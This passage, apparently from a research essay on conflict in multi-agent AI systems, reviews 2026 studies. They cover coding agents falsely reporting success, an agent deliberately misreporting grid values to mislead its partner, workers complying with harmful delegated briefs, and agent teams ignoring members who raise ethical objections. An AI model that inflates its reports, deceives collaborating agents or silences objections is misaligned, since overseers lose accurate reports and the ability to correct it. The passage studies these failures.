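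Other cases look more like plain error. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims, or 69.3%, overstated what the agent's work had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding, but the page still requested only 100. The agent had done real work, and its false report was apparently unintentional.

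*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that rates of false success ranged from 13% to 89% across models. On one benchmark, the rate was 44% to 52% in ordinary settings and 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions. We can't tell from this drop whether the agents had been exaggerating or making honest mistakes, because a checker can deter the first and correct the second before the agent reports. Either way, a lead that can check a worker's claims should receive fewer false ones.

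By the covariance test for potential conflict, whether a worker and its lead are in conflict depends on what the worker's training rewarded. Let *z* be how much of the subtask the lead believes is finished. If training rewarded reports that looked complete, the worker does better by that standard as *z* rises, even when the work is undone. The lead does worse as *z* rises above the amount actually finished. Their interests are then opposed, and an exaggerated report is actual conflict. If training rewarded only accuracy, the same report is a mistake.

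*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with known incentives. One agent knew the value of each cell on a grid, and its partner had to choose a cell based on the first agent's reports. The first agent's reward depended on both the joint result and its own. It often swapped the values of a cell worth 1 and a cell worth 2 in its reports, so that the partner took the worse cell and left the better one.

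This is opposition, and a measure of joint performance could miss it. If there are two cells and each agent takes one, the total is 3 whether or not the first agent lies. Like a lead, that agent compiled the results and held information that its partner couldn't check, though it was not a lead. The arrangement would become dangerous in a pipeline if a developer scored the lead on its own contribution as well as on the final answer.

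### Refusals and ignored objections

A worker that refuses its brief opposes the lead openly. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests, first with each model working alone and then with it as a lead that could pass the task to a worker running on the same model. The table counts only outright refusals, and the last column is the share of the lead's briefs that the worker refused.

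| Model | Refused when working alone | Briefs from the lead | Worker refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 14 | 86% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55% | 21 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 32 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 35 | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 57% | 40 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 44 | 9% |

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because leads didn't pass on the requests they refused and often reworded the others. Still, five of the six models refused less often as workers, and Qwen3-Max refused far less often. The DeepSeek pair is the most organism-like in the table on the conflict axis, since the worker almost always went along. A high score is undesirable here, because designers should want to keep the kind of conflict that refusals represent.

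Groups can also avoid conflict by ignoring whoever objects. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks where the most profitable solution was unethical. The consultants emailed one another in various structures, some with managers over specialists, and the software teams had a project manager that divided the work. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics than the single agents. Human raters scored 74 of the consulting proposals for ethics, giving the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

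Single agents refused more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores. When some consultants refused to take part or raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that combined the contributions was therefore less likely to refuse, and the final proposal showed no trace of the disagreement. There is less direct evidence that leads misstate workers' results, but leaving out a worker that objects has a similar effect on the reader.

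In biological terms, the excluded agents had a potential conflict with the rest, who resolved it by removing their influence. This limited the damage to the group's business score, much as policing protects a colony's productivity. Open disagreement does seem to harm a group's results. When Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations, some of which mixed ordinary agents with agents told to ignore ethics, those with the best combinations of business and ethics scores often contained only one sort of agent. But agreement did not guarantee good conduct, since some of the uniform groups consisted entirely of agents told to ignore ethics.

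Much of the remaining gap came from agents pursuing different subgoals without opposing each other. Consultants with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, never considered whether the proposal was right, because their managers had not asked them to. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced program for recommending news approved a colleague's version that maximised misinformation, without mentioning the difference. The agent had grounds to object but didn't, so the trace shows no sign of conflict.

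The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap on a hospital-treatment task and on the consulting tasks, where the gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 1. The gap stayed at 0.142 on news recommendation, although both the teams and the single agents behaved better than before. A better model may object more readily to problems it notices, but it can't object to an omission it can't see from its brief. A directed team will then have no conflict, because no worker has the aim that the lead left out.
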